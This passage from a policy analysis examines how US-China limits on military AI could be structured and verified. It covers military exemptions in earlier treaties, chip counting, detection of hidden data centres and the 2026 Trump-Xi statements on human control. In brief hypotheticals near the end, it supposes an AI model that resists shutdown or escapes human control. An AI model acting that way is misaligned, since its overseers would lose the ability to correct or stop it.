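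Congress added conditions on sampling, which can reveal secret nuclear work from traces in dust or water. Under *22 U.S.C. § 8152*, the IAEA may not sample a wide area at a specified American location unless the president first reports to Congress. The president must find, among other things, that the sampling would improve the IAEA's ability to detect undeclared work in a country without nuclear weapons. Inspectors could therefore practise at American sites for work elsewhere, with little risk of discovering anything about American bombs.

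Other countries could accept this because they lost little by it. In *22 USC 8101*, Congress describes the protocol as "completely voluntary" and says the United States joined to support non-proliferation and to open its civilian facilities to the same inspections as other countries'. Those inspections were not meant to show that the United States had no nuclear weapons. A secret American warhead plant would not violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so using the exemption to hide one would not conceal a violation.

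The same clause would do much more damage in an agreement that capped AI training for both the United States and China. Each country would have promised to restrain its military but could close the sites where a breach was most likely to inspectors. Japan accepted the clause from a country that owed it no inspections, but Beijing has no reason to accept it in an agreement that binds both sides.

### Military emissions

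Climate agreements show that a military exemption can persist in how emissions are counted after it has disappeared from the rules. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission limits for industrialised countries. At the same conference, after pressure from the Pentagon, governments decided that national totals would exclude emissions from multilateral operations under the UN Charter and from fuel sold for international flights and shipping, whether civilian or military. Countries were to report both separately. A fighter jet's emissions therefore counted towards its country's limit during training at home but not during a UN-authorised war abroad.

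That was an exception to the obligation, because an air force could burn more fuel abroad without its government having to cut emissions elsewhere. The United States had sought this exception, and the other parties kept it even though the United States never ratified the protocol.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 does not mention armed forces. Governments choose their own targets and report their emissions under common guidelines, which let them combine military figures with others to protect secrets. Many governments report military fuel use only partly or not at all. A country's target can therefore formally cover its armed forces while outsiders cannot check their share of emissions.

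Nobody knows exactly how much of the world's military emissions goes unreported. Scientists for Global Responsibility and the Conflict and Environment Observatory estimated in 2022 that militaries and their suppliers cause about 5.5 per cent of global greenhouse-gas emissions, extrapolating from the few countries with usable data. The unreported share is smaller, because governments already count some of these emissions under other headings, such as a tank factory's under industry.

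The US government has since sought a broader exception in another environmental treaty. During the 2025 negotiations on plastic pollution, it proposed a clause, possibly to be titled "General Exclusion", under which the convention would not stop a party from taking measures that "the Party considers necessary for the protection of national security". Each government would have decided for itself when the clause applied. Because the clause was not limited to withholding information, it could have excused a party from the treaty's other obligations as well.

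### How far the precedents apply to AI

| Provision | Kind of exception | What the military may do | Use in an AI agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical convention: permitted purposes | Obligation, limited by purpose and quantity | Use toxic chemicals for anything except poisoning people | Purpose is hard to check; a limit on compute could stand in for quantity |
| Chemical convention: managed access | Inspection, partial | Hide unrelated secrets, but must offer other proof | The principle carries over; the methods mostly do not |
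| US law: presidential refusal | Inspection, potentially total | Nothing extra, but inspectors may never get in | Would remove most of the value of inspecting military sites |
| INFCIRC/153, paragraph 14 | Inspection, while material is in military use | Run reactors, but not make bombs | Might suit chips, which can be counted; does not suit models |
| US Additional Protocol: security exemption | Inspection, at sensitive sites | Keep the weapons that the Non-Proliferation Treaty already allows | Poor precedent for a limit that binds both sides equally |
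| Kyoto: multilateral operations | Obligation | Emit outside the national limit | Similar to exempting military training runs from a cap |
| Paris: combined or missing figures | Inspection, through incomplete reports | Nothing extra, but its share is hard to see | A warning against letting militaries report only totals |
| Trade agreement, Article XXI | Both | Withhold information and depart from trade rules | The paragraph on information would be much less harmful |
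| US proposal on plastics | Obligation, self-judged | Whatever its government considers necessary | Would let either side leave the cap whenever it chose |

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best precedent for binding a military while protecting its secrets, but its methods suit things that are hard to move and easy to recognise. Nerve agent leaves traces on walls and in soil, and a test can show whether it is present without revealing what else is in the building. Physical sampling cannot identify a forbidden AI model, and the same model can serve both civilian and military work.

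Some of the convention's protections would defeat an AI inspection. The host is allowed to log off its computers, which probably hold unrelated secrets at a chemical site but are what inspectors have come to see at a data centre. Part X also exempts departing staff and their private cars from inspection. It would be difficult to smuggle out tonnes of nerve agent that way, but an officer could carry out a model on a drive. The host of a chemical inspection can have five days between learning the location and granting access, which is ample time to copy a model elsewhere and erase the original.

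Copying also undermines the bargain in paragraph 14. Uranium in a submarine is no longer in the civilian stock, and the IAEA knows how much was removed. If a ministry withdraws an AI model from a monitored laboratory, the laboratory still has it, and the ministry can make more copies. Nobody could later show that the ministry had returned or destroyed every copy.

Chips are more like uranium because governments can't copy them and inspectors can count them. An agreement could let a military withdraw a declared number of chips from inspection for secret work and return them later. A submarine reactor doesn't turn its fuel into a bomb while it runs, but a military could use the withdrawn chips to train a forbidden model the whole time. So the agreement would have to keep the number too small to train one. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly limits how much nerve agent each country may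 keep for research and protection.

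## Whether limits on secret AI programs could be checked

If a military promises to limit its AI, rivals will want proof, and the proof may expose secrets that the agreement does not cover. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) call this conflict between transparency and security the main obstacle to arms control. They tested the idea on Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. These cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming in the past two centuries.

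### Too little monitoring or too much

In their model, a state has promised not to build a weapon but could try in secret. An attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the rival detects it with probability τ. A successful attempt also comes to light, because the state wants to use its new weapon as leverage. Let *S* be the most the deal can offer for compliance, which the state loses if it is exposed, and *G* what the weapon would gain it. Leaving out the model's discounting of future gains, the state keeps its promise if

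(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × *S* ≥ λ × *G* − *k*

A state must detect a larger share of its rival's failed attempts to cheat if the rival can cheat faster. With the invented values *S* = 5, *G* = 20 and *k* = 1, monitors must detect at least half of the failed attempts if 20 per cent of all attempts succeed. If 25 per cent succeed, monitors must detect at least 73 per cent of the failures.

Too much monitoring can also undermine an agreement. Inspectors who search a base for banned weapons may learn how to attack it, and if they learn enough, their government would gain more by using that knowledge than by keeping the deal. An agreement is possible only if monitoring can deter cheating without revealing that much.

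Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office that concealed the programs also ran his personal security. He had reason to fear that inspections would put him in danger, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials mostly took his refusals as evidence that he was hiding weapons. They could make the same mistake if the PLA refused to open a data centre.

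Some agreements avoid the problem because they need no inspections. The naval powers could limit battleships in 1922 because spies could easily see ships that large being built. They could not agree to limit aircraft, because civilian factories could switch to making warplanes and only inspectors could have checked the factories. Britain's Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low some of its stocks of war material had fallen.

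The United States and the Soviet Union found another solution in 1987, when they banned land-based intermediate-range missiles. American officials had proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors in their most secret factories. They settled for less access and a sensor at a missile factory. The sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Several proposals for AI also rely on devices that check only one narrow fact.

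### Where AI falls

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) classifies technologies by two properties that affect how hard it is to monitor limits on them. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, based on a technology's appearance, how it is developed and deployed, and how fast it can be converted. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When distinguishability is low, monitors need more information, and when integration is high, they are more likely to see other secrets while collecting it.

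Vaynman and Volpe applied this scheme to 24 military technologies. The table gives some of their results.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles after about 1970: limits agreed | Warships, aircraft and tanks: limits checked by spying or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: limits with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and modern satellites: almost no limits agreed |

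They call the bottom-right cell a "dead zone". Satellites moved into it during the 1970s, as they became more versatile and common. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, so the Soviet Union wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to include the American Space Shuttle. The United States refused, and had no good way to prove the Shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal too much about American space systems. The biological weapons treaty is the only agreement in this cell, and it has major verification problems.

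Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone too. Any sign of a system's purpose would be hidden in its code, and armies and companies will use AI so widely that inspecting it could expose many other secrets. They conclude that efforts to control it will face "insurmountable challenges".

The prediction is reasonable for AI in weapons but less convincing for the training of large models. It goes beyond the cases tested, because the data set excludes technologies that only form part of a weapon or improve its performance, as AI usually does. Training a large model also requires thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which are easier to detect than code.

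The need to distinguish military from civilian uses also depends on the rule. If a cap on training covers everyone, any run above it is a breach, whoever conducts it. Coe and Vaynman note that the powers could similarly have banned all motor vehicles in the 1920s, civilian as well as military. Violations would have been easy to detect, but the economic cost would have been enormous. A universal training cap would also restrict civilian work, though much less. If the cap exempted militaries, checking compliance would again require distinguishing military from civilian runs.

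### Counting chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out one of the first detailed systems for verifying limits on AI training. Governments would track specialised AI chips from the factory so that nobody could secretly collect a large number of them, and inspectors would then check a random sample of the chips. Shavit cites closely related work by Mauricio Baker on the lessons of nuclear arms control.

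Checking a small sample of chips can be enough to detect a forbidden run. If a military declares 71,000 chips and uses a tenth of them for such a run, inspectors who check 50 at random have a better than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one that took part (1 − 0.9⁵⁰), provided they can recognise it. But no sample will find those 7,100 chips if the military leaves them off the declared list, so the other checks depend on a complete count.

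New chips are fairly easy to count because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the memory these chips need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at factories could record how many chips went to an army without entering its bases. They would still need access, or chips that report their location, to confirm that the army had not moved the chips to an undeclared site.

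Chips already in use are harder to count. Epoch AI, a research institute, traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The remaining 4.5 million include about 1.1 million attributed to China. Epoch AI identified the buildings for only 15 per cent of the total, though it looked only for large facilities. A hidden program with 71,000 chips would need less than 2 per cent of the 4.5 million chips not traced to an owner.

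### Looking for data centres

Satellites can look for large data centres on military bases without the host's consent. Researchers outside government already use them this way, as in the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Cooling equipment is the main feature that distinguishes a data centre from a warehouse. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellites reliable for sites above about 10 megawatts (MW), enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, and less dependable for smaller ones.

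Inspectors could also look for unexplained electricity use, but a military can generate its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity. A similar reactor could supply a large data centre without drawing on the public grid.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a secret underwater site with computing power equal to 100,000 H100s is technically possible but very demanding. Other governments would have their best chance of finding it during construction, by watching the few manufacturers of suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables. An ordinary industrial building would be much easier to disguise, because lorries could deliver the equipment and nobody would notice the staff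 arriving.

Satellite images also cannot show what a data centre is computing. A data centre on a military base might be training a forbidden model, running permitted models or forecasting the weather.

### How much a hidden site could train

Suppose a military hides a data centre with a 100 MW power supply. If each H100-class chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts (kW), including its share of cooling and other equipment, the site can run about 71,000. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. In practice, training achieves only part of that speed, here 40 per cent. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the site would perform

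71,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The assumption of 1.4 kW per chip is slightly cautious. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses the data sheet for Nvidia's servers to estimate 130 MW for 100,000 H100s, or 1.3 kW each, though this probably leaves out cooling for the building. Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of thumb implies only 1 kW, which would raise the total to 3.1 × 10²⁶. At 1.4 kW, the total would be 1.7 × 10²⁶ with 30 per cent utilisation and 2.8 × 10²⁶ with 50 per cent. Newer chips do more work per watt, and 8-bit arithmetic can nearly double the speed, so a modern hidden site could do considerably more than the basic estimate.

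Epoch AI has estimated that training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, released in 2023, and about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, one of the largest models of 2025. The hidden site could therefore train a model with ten times GPT-4's compute in three months and match Grok 4's in under seven. The leading models of late 2026 may have used more compute, but developers publish few figures. The site would probably trail the largest companies, but the gap would be too small to reassure a rival.

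The next table applies the same assumptions to smaller sites. The last column shows how long each site would take to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where the ban in MIRI's draft treaty begins.

| Power supply | Chips | FLOP in 90 days | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 71,000 | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 10 hours |
| 10 MW | 7,100 | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 4 days |
| 1 MW | 710 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 41 days |
| 100 kW | 71 | 2.2 × 10²³ | 13 months |

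Satellites would have a good chance of finding a 100 MW site unless its owner hid it well. A 10 MW site, where a military could still train a model on the scale of GPT-4, would be near the limit of what they can detect. They would probably miss a 1 MW site, which could train a model above MIRI's ceiling in six weeks. Satellites could help enforce a cap on the largest training runs, but enforcing a cap as low as MIRI's would have to rely mainly on chip records, inspections and informants.

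Better algorithms will make hidden sites harder to find. If the compute needed for a given model kept falling to a third each year, as in the leakage example, a model that takes 100 MW today would take about 11 MW in two years. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as violations need less compute, finding hidden sites will be the first part of verification to fail.

A military could also divide a large training run among several small sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that this would be very hard to keep secret, partly because inspectors who found one site could trace its connections to the rest. But inspectors need access to at least one site, so a right to refuse inspections at military bases would remove much of this protection.

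Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, is even harder to detect. A fine-tuning run of 10²² FLOP would take about four days on 71 chips. Shavit says his system doesn't cover small training runs, fine-tuning or the use of copied models on consumer hardware. A drone that recognises tanks needs only a small model, so counting chips in data centres would reveal almost nothing about how an army uses AI in battle.

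### Checking a classified data centre from inside

Once a military has declared a data centre, its rival needs to know what the chips are doing. Inspectors could watch the site, but they might see classified work. Most recent proposals therefore try to get evidence from the hardware without revealing the model or its data.

In Shavit's design, each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model in its memory, and the military keeps a record of each training run, including the data and settings. Inspectors receive hashes, short fingerprints of these files that do not reveal their contents. The two sides then repeat parts of the training in a secure facility to check whether the recorded run would have produced the snapshots. If the results match, the inspectors know how much compute the run used without seeing the model.

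How to check limits on secret AI programs remains a research problem. Shavit presented a design with several unsolved parts, and cryptographic proofs of the whole computation were too slow for large models. Many older chips also lack the security features the design needs.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), describes six kinds of evidence for checking compliance. One comes from security features inside AI chips. Two come from devices added to the data centre: network taps that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure power use or other physical signals. The other three come from whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. The paper covers only the use of thousands of chips for several months, so it does not claim that these methods would catch small runs.

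Features built into chips offer the most detailed evidence but may be the hardest for a military to accept. A Chinese general would worry that an American-designed chip that sends data to inspectors also sends data to the NSA, and an American general would have the same worry about a Chinese device. Added devices are easier to accept because both countries could examine them before fitting them to existing chips. But Baker and colleagues warn that until researchers make substantial progress, a determined government could probably evade both the chip features and the added devices.

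In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover that work. Under one of their schemes, governments would install simple verification devices in data centres and build a separate data centre, checked by both sides, to analyse the evidence while keeping the underlying data private. They judge that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. For AI in weapons, they expect verification to be "limited" even then.

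They also recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, which would ease the conflict that Coe and Vaynman describe. Inspectors could learn far more about an army's other activities at a military data centre under a missile base than at one in an office park. Refusing to move the data centre from the base would make inspection harder to accept, but it would not prove cheating.

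A military could keep any chips it doesn't need switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten describe continuous checks that unverified hardware is not running, with the shutdown of a whole facility as a last resort. Checking idle chips would reveal few secrets. But they assess only technical feasibility, and a military would not willingly switch off chips it used for intelligence or air defence.

How hard a limit is to check also depends on the rule chosen. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that stronger verification may be necessary if an agreement covers military AI and cheating could bring a strategic advantage. It also says that checking only totals, such as a model's training compute, would probably not be enough. Checking stricter rules would require more information about the work itself, which is what a military most wants to protect.

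### Spies and whistleblowers

People can reveal things that satellites and sensors miss. An engineer on a secret project knows whether it is training a forbidden model, even if the site uses only 1 MW. Whistleblower programs are ready to use because they need no new technology. Baker and colleagues caution that the programs' success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

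Military secrecy makes whistleblowers less likely to come forward. A classified project can employ a small, carefully vetted staff, and an officer who told foreign inspectors about it could go to prison. Iraq hid most of its biological weapons program until Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. Syria's weapons experts spoke to inspectors only after the regime had fallen. A treaty could require each country to protect people who report violations, but they would have to rely on the government they were reporting for that protection.

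National intelligence agencies can investigate without the other side's permission, so no exemption or refusal can stop them. But their evidence may also be secret. If Washington accused the PLA of hiding a data centre based on a spy's report, it might have to choose between convincing other governments and protecting the spy.

### Which limits need access

The table summarises how far each method has developed and how it would work at a military site.

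| Method | Present state | At a military site |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | In use | Need no permission; see large buildings but not their work |
| Intelligence agencies | In use | Need no permission; may miss small projects |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Ready, with precedents elsewhere | Possible, but secrecy and punishment discourage people |
| Chip registry | Partial public estimates; full tracking is a proposal | Counts new deliveries from outside; finding or checking existing chips needs more |
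| Human inspectors | Used in other treaties | Effective, but need access and may see secrets |
| Features inside chips | Some components in use; full system unproven | Could protect secrets, but both sides must trust the chips |
| Network taps and sensors | Early designs; some suitable parts may exist | Easier to trust, but need installation inside |
| Proofs about training | Research stage | Could hide the model, but need trusted records and hardware |

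A limit on the size of military data centres would be the easiest to check from outside. If two countries promised to build no undeclared site above, say, 50 MW, satellites and spies would have a reasonable chance of exposing a breach. Factory records could also show how many new chips each military received. These checks could support a freeze on an exempt military program. In the earlier leakage example, such a freeze preserved most of the cap's effect. The checks would work less well if either country began with a large undeclared stock of chips.

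Checking a limit on what a known military data centre trains would require devices or inspectors inside it. Neither country could rely on such devices yet, but with more development they could within a few years. The military would have to let its rival verify the hardware, though not necessarily see its models.

Limits on small training runs, fine-tuning or copying would remain largely uncheckable even if inspectors had access to the main sites, because the work could move to a few servers elsewhere. Most rules about AI in weapons would also be largely uncheckable, because an army could change a drone's software after an inspection without the inspectors knowing.

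For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting behaviour that other states can observe. A ban on cyberattacks against power grids is an example, since the victim would notice the damage even if it struggled to prove who was responsible. This approach detects violations only after they happen. It also works poorly for promises about human control, because a missile launch looks the same from outside whether a machine or an officer decided on it.

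## What governments have agreed on military AI so far

Governments have promised to keep a human in charge of weapons more often than they have promised anything else about military AI, though this promise is among the hardest to check. Biden and Xi made the best-known version in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese government published a matching sentence. Both accounts added that the two countries should develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner".

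The sentence on nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi agreed on covers only the final decision. Suppose an AI system wrongly reported that missiles were approaching and recommended a response, and a president with six minutes to decide followed its advice. A human would have made the decision, as the two leaders promised, even though it relied mostly on the AI system's analysis. In 2022, at a conference reviewing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France made a broader promise to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Biden's framework for national-security AI contained the same words, but his agreement with Xi did not.

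The Lima statement is political, so neither country could bring a legal claim over a breach. It provides for no inspections or exchange of data. Its sentence about developing AI prudently doesn't rule out any system. Neither government appears to have renounced the statement.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to open talks on AI. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) called the planned meeting the first US-China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration. After the leaders' September summit, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using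 the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

At most, the channel obliges the two governments to communicate. It may not cover military accidents. If a PLA drone swarm lost contact with its operators and flew towards an American ship, officers might use the existing military telephone links instead. China has left calls on those links unanswered before. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon.

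In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models "before their release" and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. Like the American review of frontier models, testing before release would miss a model that an army trains for its own use.

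The two governments even gave different accounts of whether they had agreed on a name for the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence". Asked about this the next day, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said only that China took the American position seriously and respected the American wording. The two governments' accounts of the May summit had also differed. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* reports that the White House claimed agreement on Iran and on North Korea's nuclear weapons, while Chinese statements affirmed neither.

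### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, during an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Bessent described the result on CNBC the next day, in remarks reported by The Straits Times. He said humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". He later said both sides agreed that a human must be involved in launching any "major military operation".

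The official Chinese account of Xi's meeting with Trump, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), contains one sentence from Xi on AI. Roughly translated, it says that China and the United States should strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI security risks, and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The sentence follows a passage on drugs, illegal migration and telephone fraud. The full text does not mention military AI or armed forces.

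Xi's sentence is also a proposal about what the two countries should do. A separate passage in the Chinese text says they agreed to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship, but it does not mention AI. Trump's reported remarks list "super intelligence" as an area for cooperation, along with farm products and energy, but again do not mention its military use.

Some news reports treated the two accounts as one. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quoted both Bessent and Xinhua, but its headline attributed a military promise to both leaders.

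The Chinese text doesn't prove Bessent wrong, because official summaries of summits are short and Xi may have accepted the point privately. China's defence ministry had called for human control of weapons in March, and there seems to be no public report of Beijing disputing Bessent's account. But Trump's own description was vaguer and concerned AI in general. *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* (張, 2026) reports that he told NBC he and Xi favoured at least some minimal limits on AI. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions. Most likely, the leaders discussed human control in broad terms and Bessent gave the idea a more precise military form.

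### What the Shenzhen words would cover

Bessent's phrases conflict, because "any military decisions" would include a single drone's targeting of a truck, while "major military actions" probably would not. The next table applies the three wordings to some cases. The entries are interpretations, since neither government has offered an interpretation of its own.

| Case | Humans involved in "any military decisions" | No autonomy for "major military actions" | AI under human control (Chinese text) |
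|---|---|---|---|
| AI launches a nuclear missile | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A drone finds and attacks one truck by itself | Forbidden, unless launching the drone counts as involvement | Probably allowed | Depends on whether someone can stop it |
| AI proposes 500 targets and an officer approves each in seconds | Allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| An AI agent spreads through a power grid and chooses what to shut down | Forbidden if the operation is military | Forbidden if the operation is military and "major" | Probably forbidden if nobody can recall it |
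| An army trains a very large model | Not covered | Not covered | Covered only if the model might escape control |

What the Shenzhen understanding requires depends on the meaning of "involved". An officer could be involved by choosing a target, approving a machine's choice, or merely switching a weapon on. Under Directive 3000.09, a commander's decision to release a weapon can be enough human judgment. If that decision is also enough under the Shenzhen understanding, the United States and China could both comply without changing any weapon they have or plan to build.

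The meaning of "military" is just as unclear for spying and hacking. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, but the CIA is not. In China, the PLA has its own cyber force, but the Ministry of State Security, a civilian body, also runs hacking operations. Of two identical attacks on a power company, one could therefore count as military and the other not, depending on who ordered them. In the same CNBC interview, Bessent alleged that Chinese models were behind AI-based attacks, but he did not suggest that the understanding would stop them.

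Frudd (2026) reported in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* that Trump had spoken of "joint guardrails" at a press conference, and that the White House had not answered a request for more detail. By 28 November, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

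The understanding has no joint text, so it is doubtful that it legally binds either government. Spoken promises can bind states. In 1933 an international court held Norway to an assurance about Greenland that its foreign minister had given a Danish diplomat in conversation. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself by publicly stating that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But the judges looked for a clear promise that the state meant to be bound by. Here a Treasury secretary went on television and summarised a private conversation inconsistently, and the other government published something different, so a court would be unlikely to find an obligation.

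No one suggested limiting what either military may build. Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that the United States must stay ahead. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese users rent abroad. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described the two leaders as taking opposite positions on international rules. Trump told Fox News afterwards, however, that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not ones that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

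### The political declaration and the summits

The US government launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by late 2024, including most NATO members but not China or Russia.

The declaration is addressed to armed forces, which the AI Act leaves out. It also covers more than weapons, since the State Department's explanation of "military AI capabilities" includes software that helps commanders make decisions, combines intelligence data or runs payroll. Under the declaration, endorsing states should review the legality of new weapons, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, train operators, and test systems for clearly defined purposes. They should also be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

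The declaration's measures resemble the Pentagon's own policies, so the United States gave up little by proposing them. They are not legally binding, and each government judges its own compliance, so one that tested a targeting system badly could still say that it had tested it. The first version also asked states to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, but the revised version dropped this. The declaration asks for careful design and testing, but it does not limit how capable the systems that armies build can be.

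A separate series of summits on responsible military AI began in The Hague in the same month as the declaration. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action there. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, a similar number endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action", but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed. The signatories included Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the United States or China.

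The Spanish text made modest demands. Its 20 principles included human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and testing. States were to share information about their national oversight only where this was consistent with national security. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments were in a "prisoner's dilemma", because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries did.

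Support may have fallen without armies becoming less careful, since a state can follow a principle without signing it. The American refusal was probably due in part to the Trump administration's general dislike of international AI rules. But the summits now offer less of a basis for an agreement with China than they did in 2023, when the United States and China had at least endorsed the same document.

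### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty restricts weapons such as landmines and incendiary bombs through separate protocols, each of which binds only the states that accept it. The United States, China and Russia all belong to the convention, so a new protocol could in principle cover the most important armed forces.

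A 1995 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons banned the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently, before armies had used them widely. It does not ban developing them or provide for inspections. A protocol on autonomous weapons that followed this model would restrict their use in battle but not their development.

The convention's review conference, held in Geneva the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, was supposed to decide the next step. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reported that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Decisions require consensus, so any of the convention's 128 parties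 can block one.

The American position in Geneva is compatible with what Bessent said about Shenzhen, since a government can favour human involvement and still oppose a treaty that requires it. But Chinese officials could reasonably wonder how firm an American promise is if the United States won't negotiate a binding version.

The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. A group of government experts will spend two years developing an instrument and recommending its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. This goes further than the group's previous task, which was to formulate "elements" of an instrument. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, calling the compromise a "significant achievement", although the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of 2026. *Geneva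 talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) is less positive about the outcome.

He has the better case on armies, because no state accepted a new limit on its forces. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, said the conference had missed an opportunity. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrictions on the development and use of the rest. Procedural disputes also kept the conference from completing a routine review of how states were carrying out the existing convention, which includes rules on landmines. That failure suggests its members are unlikely to agree soon on software inspections.

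The UN General Assembly does not need consensus, so a majority of states can go further there. In October 2026, 163 states supported a committee resolution that, according to the ICRC, called for negotiating an instrument. Supporters could eventually negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as governments did to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997. But the United States, China and Russia never joined that ban, and they might also stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons.

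China's position is harder to classify than the American or Russian one. It has supported a ban on some autonomous weapons, but its papers for the talks define the weapons to be banned very narrowly. To be unacceptable, a weapon must be lethal, work without any human intervention, be impossible to stop, kill indiscriminately, and be able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Hardly any military would want such a weapon. A drone that an operator could recall would fall outside the definition even if it chose every target itself.

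### UN bodies that leave out the military

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly also set up two bodies on AI, but its resolution limits both to the "non-military domain". One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who assess research on AI's risks and benefits. The other is a global dialogue in which governments discuss how to regulate AI.

The General Assembly had already used the phrase in its first resolution on safe AI, which the United States drafted in March 2024. That resolution covered only AI systems "in the non-military domain". A resolution that China sponsored a few months later, on helping poorer countries develop AI, had the same limit. Each power excluded military AI from the text it wrote, and other states accepted this without a vote. The two powers have in practice exempted military AI reciprocally, though from discussion and research rather than from any duty.

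There is a reasonable case for the limit. Military questions would have drawn the panel into disputes about particular wars, and some governments might have refused to support it. Other UN bodies deal with arms control. Governments held informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026, but these could not adopt rules.

The division still leaves a gap. If the panel found evidence that a certain kind of model tends to resist shutdown, its report could discuss the danger in commercial use but not on an army's network, where a failure could be worse. The experts in Geneva might not take up the question either, because their mandate concerns weapons that attack targets and does not cover a model that plans supply routes.

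### Promises about use

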